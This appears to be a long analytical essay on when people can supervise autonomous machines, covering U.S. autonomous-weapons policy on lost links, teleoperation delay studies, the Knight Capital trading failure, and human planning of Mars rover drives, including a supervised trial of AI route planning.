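The dispute is sharpest over weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports a belief that lethal autonomous weapons would allow military operations where communications are degraded or denied and existing systems may not work. The military argument is serious, because an enemy with a jammer can turn back any drone that is programmed to fly home when it loses its link. But if the drone is programmed to start choosing its own targets instead, the enemy can remove it from human control by jamming it, possibly over a town full of civilians.

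The first version of Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, was issued in 2012. It covered semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only targets that a person has selected. On an uncrewed platform, such a weapon had to be designed so that it would not select and attack new targets if communications were degraded or lost. It could still attack a target that an authorised person had already chosen.

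The January 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* omits that sentence. It has no separate rule for lost communications, though it lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe, an area and other limits that match what commanders intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing. If the link is down, the weapon cannot get that input and has to stop. But a weapon that is still within its limits may carry on, however long its operator has been out of contact.

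The deletion changed less than it might seem to. The U.S. Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one whose targets are selected by an operator. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link would therefore have an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The restriction used to be an explicit design rule for semi-autonomous weapons, but it now follows from the definitions, which makes it easier to overlook. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

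Another change in 2023 made the link more important. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the 2012 version exempted certain defensive weapons from senior review only if people were located with them, so that someone could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Under the 2023 version, the supervisor of such a weapon can be somewhere else. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, and a remote operator can do that only while the link works.

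A newer version of the directive may have replaced the 2023 wording. President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Some members of Congress want the 2012 rule back. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in June. Its "Degraded communications safeguard" section would extend the rule to fully autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, and would bar them from attacking any individual target or general class of target that no authorised operator had selected. The section does not settle whether an operator who approves a class, such as one model of tank, has selected every tank of that model.

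A separate proposal got further in Congress that month. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill included rules for autonomous weapons, among them requirements for means of intervention or termination and for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A distant operator cannot take manual control when the link is down, so such a requirement also needs a rule for lost contact.

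Much of the disagreement comes from treating a machine's freedom as a single quantity. A drone that has lost contact with its pilot needs more freedom to navigate, because nobody else can steer it around a storm, but it does not need more freedom to decide whom to attack. The case for restricting a machine's choices is strongest for actions that people cannot undo and did not approve beforehand, because without a link they cannot veto them. The military counterargument has some merit, since a force that attacks only targets chosen in advance will miss some that appear later. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable can still attack some of these targets, but only within the cable's length. Beyond that range, a commander has to accept either missed targets or attacks that no person can call off.

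### When stopping is dangerous

A few machines cannot stop and wait for help when something goes wrong. A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right time and for long enough to enter orbit. If its computer shuts the engine down and waits for instructions, the spacecraft flies past, so engineers program it to recover from a fault and continue the burn. New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in July 2015, had similar instructions for its closest approach. An overloaded computer had put it into safe mode ten days earlier, when controllers still had time to intervene. If a fault occurred during the flyby, the computer was to restart and rejoin the planned sequence, because waiting would have meant missing the only chance to see Pluto up close.

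Elsewhere, the danger of stopping depends on where the system is. A car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that drives on, and the same may be true of a car in a tunnel with a fire behind it. An aircraft has to come down somewhere. A vehicle under an ice shelf can hover or settle on the seabed, but its battery will run out there and no ship can reach it.

Most of these machines do have a safe state, even if it is further away. The car can clear the crossing before it stops, and the aircraft can fly to a landing site that its pilot chose before take-off. Engineers have to give such machines enough autonomy to get there, but that is much less than they would need to decide how to continue the mission.

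Very few cases remain where buying more equipment would not restore the link and the machine has no safe default. Some arise suddenly, as when a tunnel collapses behind a robot that is running out of power, or a fibre snaps when a vehicle is too far under the ice for sound to reach the ship. Others arise in unexplored places, where people cannot install relays until a machine has found the way. The machine must then keep acting without anyone to correct it. People can still set its aim in advance, usually to get out or to finish a manoeuvre they have already approved, but they cannot foresee everything it will meet. The underwater vehicle Ran disappeared under the ice in 2024 on a route its operators had programmed, and they never found out why.

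## When is a person too slow to step in?

Even over a working link, a stop command can arrive after the damage is done. Delay also means the operator has to act on old information. For example, someone using a shower that is slow to warm up may turn the tap, feel no change, turn it further, and scald themselves a few seconds later. Turning the tap a little and waiting takes longer, but it works because nothing bad happens during the wait.

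### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, engineers were considering whether people on Earth could operate machines in space. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested whether people could handle objects from a distance despite a transmission delay, and found that they could. Some had supposed that the delay would make this impossible, according to *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967).

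In the first experiment in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), an operator had to grasp a small block with a remote-controlled hand. The hand could move in two directions and close its grip. The operator could see it clearly, but it responded to each command after a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. People could still do the task at the longest delay, but it took them longer.

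Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to study more complex tasks. Without any instruction, most operators made a move, stopped, waited to see the result, and then made a correction. Ferrell called this strategy "move-and-wait". It avoids the mistake of the person in the shower, who keeps correcting before the last correction has taken effect.

Because operators behaved so regularly, the researchers could predict how long a task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a formula for the completion time, which simplifies to

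*T* = *T*₀ + *N*(*r* + *d*) + *d*

where *N* is the number of moves, *r* is the operator's reaction time and *d* is the delay. *T*₀ covers everything else, including the first reaction, the movements themselves and the final grasp.

Suppose a task needs five moves, *T*₀ is 4 seconds and the operator's reaction time is 0.2 seconds. Without a delay, the task takes 4 + 5 × 0.2 = 5 seconds. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, it takes 4 + 5 × 3.4 + 3.2 = 24.2 seconds, nearly five times as long. Each further second of delay adds six seconds. If the task needed fifty moves, each further second would add 51 seconds.

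Ferrell's remote hand was very simple, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for a machine that moved more like a human arm. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970), a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised at MIT, used an arm with six degrees of freedom, meaning it could move in three directions and rotate about three axes. To create a delay, Black threaded a single video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second, 26.25 inches further along the tape, played it back 3.5 seconds later.

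Three students who had never used such an arm stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg. They did 360 trials, half with the delay. All three adopted move-and-wait without being told about it. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay, though a different delay would have produced a different factor. The average time rose linearly with the number of waits, as Ferrell had found.

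The delay did the most harm to the final positioning, which needed the most precision and therefore the most waits. Waiting was also difficult because the students had to hold the controls still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even their breathing could move the arm out of line. Black recommended adding a brake to hold the controls in place, which would be cheap but would not shorten the delay.

Another remedy is to have the remote machine do some steps automatically. McCandlish simulated a task in which the operator could leave three delicate steps to automatic routines: gripping a block, finding the hole for it, and lowering it into place. The operator chose when to start each routine and could switch it off. The routines did more to relieve operators of close visual work than to save time, and operators tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves that it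 was doing what they intended.

In all of these experiments, delay made human control slow but left it possible.

### When the machine will not wait

The blocks in these experiments stayed where the operators left them. Move-and-wait is much less useful if the situation keeps changing during the wait, or if the operator has a deadline.

*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes an experiment in which participants steered the tip of a robot arm through a circuit of eight gates, with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials, they began to move and pause. To keep them from waiting, the researchers then gave them 90 seconds for each circuit and sounded a beep when it was time to pass each gate. Under this time pressure, participants strayed further from the path than when they set their own pace, and their average error rose as the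 delay grew. With only twelve participants, the differences between delays were not statistically significant for the group as a whole, so the experiment is weak evidence on the size of the effect.

Delay can also make the control system unstable. Some remote-controlled robots have force feedback, meaning the controls push back against the operator's hand when the robot touches something. If the push arrives late, it may move the hand at the wrong moment, which sends the robot a mistaken command. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, describes two German space robots. The first flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993 with a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, which was too long for force feedback. The second, on the International Space Station from 2004, had a direct link to the ground with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and its operators could feel what it touched.

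Making every correction more gradual can keep such a system stable. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* proposes a hand controller that resists quick movements, so the operator cannot send corrections faster than the delay allows. This approach fails if the machine needs quick corrections to stay upright.

#### Errors that grow during the delay

An unstable system is one in which a small error grows by itself. In the simplest case, an error that starts at size *x*₀ has grown after *t* seconds to

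*x*(*t*) = *x*₀*e*<sup>*λt*</sup>

where *λ* is the rate of growth per second. If a correction takes *τ* seconds to arrive, the error will have multiplied by *e*<sup>*λτ*</sup> in the meantime.

Imagine someone on Earth trying to balance a pole on a motorised cart on the Moon. The pole is one metre long, with nearly all of its weight at the top. Its growth rate is the square root of gravity divided by length, which in the Moon's weak gravity is √(1.62/1), or about 1.27 per second. The picture and the command together take 2.56 seconds to travel between the Moon and Earth. During that time the error multiplies by

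*e*<sup>1.27 × 2.56</sup> ≈ 26

Once the pole is toppling, a one-degree tilt therefore grows to about 26 degrees before any correction arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. When a person balances the same pole by hand on Earth, stronger gravity raises the growth rate to about 3.1 per second. But the only delay is a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, so the tilt almost doubles before they respond, and most people can learn to balance it.

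A computer with a model of how the pole falls can predict where it will be in 2.56 seconds and send the right command for that moment. But it cannot predict that a wheel will hit a stone just after the camera has sent its latest picture. If the cart can recover only from tilts of less than 10 degrees, any jolt of more than about 0.4 degrees will bring the pole down, however skilled the operator or large the team, because the correction will arrive too late.

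The amount of information that a link can carry sets a separate limit, which control theorists call the data-rate theorem. To keep the system above stable, the link has to carry more than

*R* = *λ* / ln 2

bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the pole is leaning left or right, so each bit can at best halve the controller's uncertainty about the pole. Meanwhile, the instability doubles that uncertainty every (ln 2)/*λ* seconds. To keep up, the controller needs at least one bit per doubling. The pole on the Moon doubles its error about every 0.54 seconds, so the minimum is about 1.8 bits per second.

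Almost any link can carry that much, and even an underwater vehicle's acoustic modem can carry far more. The problem for the pole is delay, so a link with more capacity would not help unless the signal also arrived sooner.

Training only partly makes up for delay. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites research by Held and colleagues which found that people essentially cannot adapt their movements to delays as short as 0.3 seconds, and stop experiencing the remote machine's movements as their own. The students in Black's study moved the arm too far at first and improved with practice. They learned to make better moves between waits, but not to work as if there were no delay.

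A person can be too slow to control a machine even from inside it. Several types of fighter aircraft are designed to be unstable because this makes them more agile, and a computer adjusts the control surfaces many times a second to stop them from tumbling. The pilot could not make these adjustments, but still decides where to fly and whether to attack. Engineers likewise leave the first response to an electrical fault to protective devices that act in milliseconds. In these cases, people are too slow only for a narrow task whose purpose and limits they can set in advance.

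### Moving people closer

Signals cannot travel faster than light, but people can sometimes reduce the delay by moving closer to the machine. Lester and Thronson (2011), in *Human Space Exploration and Human Space Flight*, argue that astronauts could operate robots on the Moon from a station nearby, without landing. They put the limit for an operator at the distance light travels in a few hundred milliseconds, beyond which the delay seriously interferes with thinking and acting in real time. They call this distance the "cognitive scale of the universe".

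They base this on what people manage in other kinds of remote work and play:

| Two-way delay | What people can do, according to Lester and Thronson |
|---|---|
| About 100 ms or less | Work by touch, using full force feedback |
| 150 ms | Hold a telephone conversation at the recommended maximum delay |
| 200 ms | Play online games, though the delay becomes noticeable |
| 300 ms | Perform remote surgery, in the case of many surgeons |
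| 500 ms | Perform precise surgical tasks after proper training; online games are unpleasant or unplayable |
| 1,000–2,000 ms | Fly military drones, although landing them is less forgiving |

A signal takes about 2,600 milliseconds to travel from Earth to the Moon and back, which is well outside this range. Lester and Thronson therefore suggest putting the astronauts near one of two points, L1 and L2, where a spacecraft can hold its position relative to Earth and the Moon using little fuel. L1 is about 61,500 kilometres from the Moon on the side facing Earth, and L2 is on the far side. A signal from either point takes about 410 milliseconds to reach the lunar surface and return.

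The driver of the digger heading for a pit had 2 seconds to stop it and needed 1.5 seconds to react. From L1, the loop time would be 0.41 + 1.5 = 1.91 seconds, so the command would arrive with 0.09 seconds to spare. If processing the video added more delay than that, the digger would go over the edge unless it slowed down a little.

Lester and Thronson describe L1 and L2 as just inside the limit, but their figures show that the limit depends on the job. A delay of 410 milliseconds is too long for work by touch and uncomfortable for a fast game, though skilled people can perform surgery with it.

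Later research on remote surgery supports the general range but not a single threshold. Farajiparvar and colleagues report a study of a robotic system for placing stents in heart arteries, in which delays of 100 to 250 milliseconds made no significant difference. Operators could still do the job at 400 milliseconds, but their performance suffered beyond that. *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, which measured brain activity, puts the critical point for the right hand at 150 milliseconds. At 200 and 300 milliseconds, many participants had already begun to move and wait. The studies measured different things, and an operator may well notice a delay much too short to affect the result.

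Software can make up for some of the delay. In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, a system that compensates for latency cut the time operators needed to move pegs by 13.6 per cent at a delay of 900 milliseconds. They were still about 20 per cent slower than operators working without the system at 600 milliseconds, so shortening the delay by a third saved more time than the software did.

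The case for moving people closer is even stronger at Mars, where a signal from Earth takes minutes to make the round trip. From Deimos, the outer of the planet's two moons, the round trip would take about 130 milliseconds. Lester and Thronson also think an operator with good cameras and sensors might experience the surface more fully than an astronaut in a bulky spacesuit. They see little benefit in moving people closer than about 15,000 kilometres, because human perception and response would then be the main source of delay.

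Physics rules out real-time control only for people who stay on Earth. Nobody has yet built a crewed station at L1, L2 or Deimos, and a space agency that decides not to pay for one is choosing a slower or more autonomous robot to save money.

### Is a fast machine beyond supervision?

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write that highly autonomous systems typically run faster than people can react, which makes real-time monitoring impossible. They suggest reducing the speed or scope of these systems' decisions to a level people can monitor, but acknowledge that this would make the systems less useful. They call this a dilemma between effective supervision and performance.

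Liu and Xu's first claim holds only where nobody can slow the system, or where slowing it would defeat its purpose. Elsewhere, slowing the system to allow supervision reduces its performance, as with the digger, and the loss can be large. A trading firm that paused for a person to approve every order would lose most of its trades to faster rivals, and no firm could afford to do so alone. An exchange could slow all its members equally by matching orders in auctions at fixed intervals, much as stock exchanges already do at the start of the day.

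A supervisor may not need to follow every action. Someone who watches the total value of a firm's trades can notice that something is wrong and stop the system without reading any orders. Liu and Xu give the example of trading algorithms that destabilise a market before anyone can react, but the best-documented accident of this kind shows that people can have much more time than the machine's speed suggests.

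#### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A router called SMARS split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned and cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

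The fault came from old code. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, it would send orders indefinitely.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg.

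The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept buying and selling shares after it had filled its orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

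Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading began, but could not quickly tell where it came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made Power Peg start on those servers too.

#### How much time did people have?

Knight's router made about 1,500 unwanted trades a second on average. No person could have approved them one by one, and the first losses came too fast for anyone to prevent after the market opened. But approving trades was only one of several ways to limit the damage:

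| Opportunity | Time available | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Check the new code on all eight servers | About five days | A second technician to review the work |
| Act on the warning emails | 89 minutes | A procedure for monitoring them |
| Disconnect the router | Up to 45 minutes, with losses mounting | Clear guidance on when to disconnect |
| Block further orders at a set limit | About a second | An automatic limit linked to the orders |

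The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that Knight had limited to $2 million. The router added an average of about $2.5 million of positions every second, so at that rate it would have passed the limit in under a second. But the software did not connect the limit to the router. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied on people to watch it, gave no automatic alerts, and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

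Once trading had begun, only the automatic limit could have kept the loss very small, but a person could still have prevented most of it. If the losses had built up evenly, which is a simplification, each minute would have cost about $10 million, and disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

Disconnecting the router would have interrupted service to Knight's customers, and the staff did not know at first how serious the fault was. They spent their time on diagnosis, as most engineers would. But a person can stop a machine without knowing what is wrong with it, just as a spacecraft's computer can enter safe mode without identifying the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, they could have stopped the router first and looked for the cause afterwards.

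The SEC found that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and prices moved by more than 10 per cent. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. A firm that weighed the cost of a second technician only against its own possible losses would have ignored these effects.

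Knight Capital's trading software is therefore a poor example of a machine too fast to supervise. It traded too quickly for people to approve each trade, but the company had days to check the software, more than an hour to read its emails, and several minutes in which a prompt decision would have saved most of the money. The company could also have started more slowly, for instance by capping the number of orders the new code could send on its first morning.

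#### What the trading rules require

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied to brokers from July 2011. In the Knight case, the SEC said the rule requires brokers to have controls that systematically prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also stop orders that have an erroneous price or size or that look like duplicates. A tool that only shows people the firm's positions does not meet this requirement, because it cannot block an order.

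Under the rule, people do the slower tasks. The broker must write down its procedures and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the accident, but it mistakenly stated only that the company had "processes" in place to comply. Certification is useful only if the reviews behind it are thorough, and Knight's reviews had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

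The European Union's rules are more detailed about what people must do during trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires checks before each order, monitoring during trading and a comparison of records afterwards. The monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the triggering event, and firms must have a process for acting on alerts as soon as possible. Firms must also test their contact procedures so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

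Five seconds is a long time for a trading algorithm, but it is short enough for human intervention to be worthwhile. Suppose Knight had received an alert after five seconds and someone had taken another minute to shut the router down. At its average rate of loss, the company would have lost about $11 million, less than 3 per cent of its actual loss.

RTS 6 also requires an automatic limit on repeated executions by a trading algorithm. After a set number, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. This allows for people's slower reactions, since the system can stop within a fraction of a second and the staff member can take as long as necessary to decide whether to restart it.

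Finally, a firm must have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says a single decision should be enough to withdraw them all, and suggests a button for firms with a unified system. The firm also needs a way to stop new orders, because an algorithm like Knight's would otherwise replace the cancelled ones at once. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. If someone at Knight had pressed such a button after ten minutes and shut down the router, the company would still have owned every share it had bought by then.

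## How closely are distant space probes supervised?

People who believe that some machines have to run unsupervised often cite space probes, especially Mars rovers. Mars is between about 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A radio signal therefore takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there. A round trip takes between 6 and 45 minutes, or about 25 at the average distance. Anthropic's figure of twenty minutes for a one-way signal is near the top of the range.

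Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed in February 2021, covers about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself, or 39 metres in 25 minutes. A driver on Earth who saw a rock in the latest picture and sent a stop command at once would be too late if the rock was less than 39 metres ahead.

The driver could still move and wait, as operators of remote hands with a signal delay did in the 1960s. If the rover drove five metres at a time and stood still until the next command arrived, a 400-metre drive would need 80 moves, and the waits would add 33 hours to a little over four hours of driving. The drive would take several days, and a large antenna on Earth would have to point at Mars for most of that time. Supervising every few metres is therefore possible but very slow, whereas live driving is impossible. NASA does neither and plans about a day at a time.

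### One plan a day

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. After a drive, the rover sends pictures and readings to an orbiter, which relays them to Earth. Engineers check the rover's condition, scientists choose what to study next, and planners work out a route and write the commands. NASA's Deep Space Network, a group of large antennas in California, Spain and Australia, transmits the finished plan. The rover carries it out alone and reports back, and people start on the next plan.

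At the average distance, signals are in flight for less than 2 per cent of this cycle. The rest is spent on the drive itself, people's work, and waiting for an orbiter, for daylight or for the motors to warm up. The cycle is often longer than a day because of working hours, not distance. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, count 45 weekend plans of three sols each in about a year.

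The team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that plans the rover's driving, arm and drill work has had up to 60 engineers, according to *Roving on the Edge* by Maimone, Verma and colleagues. By 11 December 2025 the team had commanded 42.3 kilometres of driving. On 19 June that year the rover covered 411.7 metres, a record for one sol, and steered itself for 403 of them. Before such a drive, planners mark keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter even if its cameras show nothing wrong.

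Maimone and colleagues write that the rover did over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, but their table puts only 75 per cent of the distance in the mode that lets it steer round obstacles. The difference comes from what they count as autonomous. The earlier paper by Verma and colleagues, which has figures up to September 2024, includes three modes:

| Driving mode | Share of distance | What the rover does about a hazard | Counted as autonomous? |
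|---|---|---|---|
| Full avoidance | 75% | Steers round it | Yes |
| Guarded | 1% | Stops in front of it | Yes |
| Unguarded, with mapping | 15% | Maps the ground but follows the path sent from Earth | Yes |
| Unguarded, without mapping | 9% | Follows the path sent from Earth | No |

So for 15 per cent of the distance, the rover analysed the ground while driving a path that a person had drawn. The lower figure is the better measure of how often it chooses its own path. Even in full avoidance, it heads for a place that people picked and stays out of the zones they marked.

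### When the rover stops

If a drive goes wrong, the rover usually stops and waits for people to decide what to do. In autumn 2024 it began to climb out of Jezero Crater up a slope that planners had expected to be easy. The ground was so loose that the wheels slipped and several drives ended early. The planners noticed rocks poking out on the northern side of the hill, which suggested firmer ground, and got the rover there by driving it across the slope, sometimes backwards.

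A few weeks later the rover reached ground with too few visible features. It measures its progress by tracking such features from one picture to the next, and here it often found none, which stopped two drives. For the third, planners knowingly accepted a risk that the rover's rules did not allow. They switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew from the design that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The measurements kept failing for the first 26 metres and then recovered.

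In early 2024 the team stopped the rover because the brakes on one steering motor had closed too early for the third time in 156 sols. Each motor is allowed only five such events in the whole mission. Driving resumed two weeks later, after engineers found the cause and changed the settings.

The rover can usually wait like this without harm. In January 2025, the team suspended operations for twelve days when nearby wildfires closed JPL.

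### Which decisions are really out of reach?

The rover's decisions fall into all three situations, and people also make some of them without difficulty:

| Decision | Situation | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a motor that draws too much current for two seconds | Too slow | Set the limit in advance and revise it |
| Respond to a fault while the Sun disrupts the link | No link | Park the rover beforehand and leave it simple tasks |
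| Steer round a rock | Costly, since the rover could stop and wait | Mark keep-out zones beforehand and review the drive afterwards |
| Choose a destination or a rock to drill | People have enough time | Decide when they make the plan |

People can supervise some of a rover's steering, though it is the decision most often described as impossible to supervise. A moving rover has to react before anyone on Earth could, but it moves slowly and can stop safely. In guarded mode, it stops at an obstacle and people decide what it does next.

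There is some evidence of how much closer supervision would shorten a rover's drives. From March to May 2024 the ground was too rough for the self-driving software's cautious limits, so planners sent the rover only as far as they could see a safe path. Verma and colleagues report that 35 drives in this period averaged 43 metres per sol, compared with 130 metres for the 143 drives on which the rover steered itself. Part of the gap is due to the terrain, which would have slowed any driver. But if the figures are roughly right, having people choose every metre of the path reduces the distance covered by about two-thirds.

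NASA responded by changing the rover's limits. Engineers ran simulations to see whether the software could safely accept steeper slopes, among other changes, and the rover began using the new version in August 2025. Some of the new features stayed switched off because engineers had not finished testing them on the rover's twin on Earth, some of whose motors were being used for another test. Baum and Laux would count this as anticipatory oversight.

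Choosing a rock to drill takes judgement as well as time. In March 2025 the rover's operators warned that one rock was too uneven to drill under their guidelines, but the scientists badly wanted to drill it and the team decided to try. The drill's supports slipped early on and the attempt failed. People on Earth had discussed the risk and accepted it, so distance did not cause the failure.

### Letting an AI model plan the route

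Nobody steers rovers live on Mars. The two drives that an AI model planned in December 2025 were therefore not a step away from supervision, although Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* describes them as 456 metres travelled "without human control".

One of Anthropic's Claude models, running on Earth, chose the waypoints instead of human planners, using the same kind of images and slope data that they use. Engineers still tested the commands on the rover's virtual replica and approved them before sending them, and the rover's own software handled the driving as usual. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation tool that lets planners review afterwards why the rover took one path over another.

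NASA JPL gives several reasons for the trial. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that autonomous technologies can make missions more efficient, help them respond to difficult terrain and "increase science return as distance from Earth grows". Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the rover team, looked forward to tools that would help rovers drive a kilometre or more "while minimizing operator workload".

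Human planners already chose the waypoints, and having a model on Earth do it may save them time, and therefore money. Signal delay is not a reason to use the model, because commands take just as long to reach Mars whether a person or a model writes them. Saving planners' time is a reasonable motive, particularly when engineers still check the plan, but the trial was too small to show how much time the model would save.

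Isaacman's point about distance is stronger for decisions made on the rover. The uncertainty in its position grows as it drives, and in one case reported by Universe Today it reached almost 33 metres over a 655-metre drive. People have usually corrected this by matching the rover's pictures to a map made from orbit, but the rover then has to wait for a full exchange with Earth. In February 2026 Perseverance did the matching itself after a 159-metre drive, using a map that people had sent it. Its processor has faulty memory, so it accepts a position only if two runs of the program agree.

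Each time a probe makes a correction itself, it can avoid waiting for a new plan from Earth. On Titan, a moon of Saturn that NASA plans to explore with a flying robot called Dragonfly, sending a question to Earth and getting an answer takes between two and three hours, so avoiding an exchange saves more time than it would closer to Earth. People could still make the corrections if the probe waited, but supervising it at these distances usually means it explores less.

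### Paying for antennas and people

Supervising a distant probe also takes antenna time, which is scarce. More than 40 spacecraft rely on the Deep Space Network, according to Space Daily's *More than 40 spacecraft rely on NASA’s three Deep Space Network complexes* (2026). A 2023 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the network was working at capacity and that demand at times exceeded supply by as much as 40 per cent. According to Gizmodo, the audit also found that missions had received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer hours than they requested in the previous five years, and that excess demand was likely to reach about 50 per cent by the 2030s.

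An hour of antenna time spent on one spacecraft is usually unavailable to others. The hypothetical move-and-wait drive would use more than 30 hours of antenna time to cover a distance that the rover can drive by itself in one afternoon. Even if NASA had the staff to supervise every five metres, other missions would lose contact time.

NASA can buy more capacity, but slowly. A new 34-metre-wide antenna joined the network's California site in August 2026, as part of an upgrade programme that began in 2010 (NASA, 2026). The 2023 audit found the programme late and over budget. Suzanne Dodd, who directed the network at the time, said there was "no money coming" to solve its problems, according to SpaceNews.

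The network also has little backup capacity. Its sites are spread around the globe so that at least one has a given spacecraft in view as Earth turns, and if a site closes, the others cannot cover all of its hours. During the Artemis 1 flight to the Moon, an equipment failure in California took 33 hours to fix. In July 2026, wildfires forced the evacuation of the site near Madrid, according to Spaceflight Now's *Critical NASA Deep Space ground station in Spain evacuated due to wildfires* (2026). More antennas would give missions more contact and better protection against such failures, but they would not make signals arrive sooner.

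The rover's robotics team has also shrunk. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left it between September 2024 and December 2025, equal to 53.2 per cent of its size. JPL laid off five, four left because of budget cuts to the mission, and four left because the rules on remote work changed. The others moved to different jobs or returned to study. Because of further budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40 per cent of those who left. By these figures, the team went from about 47 people to about 32.

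New staff cannot fill such gaps at once. Verma and colleagues say training takes 2 to 12 months of half-time work, with route planners taking the longest. NASA does not say that the cuts led it to try AI planning in December 2025, but a smaller team would benefit from anything that reduces its workload.

Cutting staff can also delay autonomy. After layoffs in February 2024, the team had to suspend work on software that might have let the rover place instruments near a rock after driving itself there, without waiting for people to check the ground. The engineers who could have built it were needed to run the rover day to day.

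### Voyager 1 and the two-day loop

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the most distant human-made object. On 18 November 2026 it was 25.9 billion kilometres away, or one light-day, so a command takes 24 hours to arrive and the reply another 24. Yet people on Earth still control it and have repaired its computer remotely.

On 14 November 2023 Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data, although it was still receiving commands. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* explains that in early March 2024 engineers commanded the probe to transmit a copy of the memory in one of its computers. They found that a single chip storing some of the computer's code had failed.

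Nobody could replace the chip, so the team moved the code elsewhere. No single free space was large enough to hold all of it. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes how they divided the code into sections, adjusted the sections to work together from different places, and corrected every reference to the old location. They began with the code that packages reports on the probe's condition, and sent it on 18 April. Signals took 22.5 hours each way, so the first readable report in five months did not arrive until 20 April. Normal science resumed by June.

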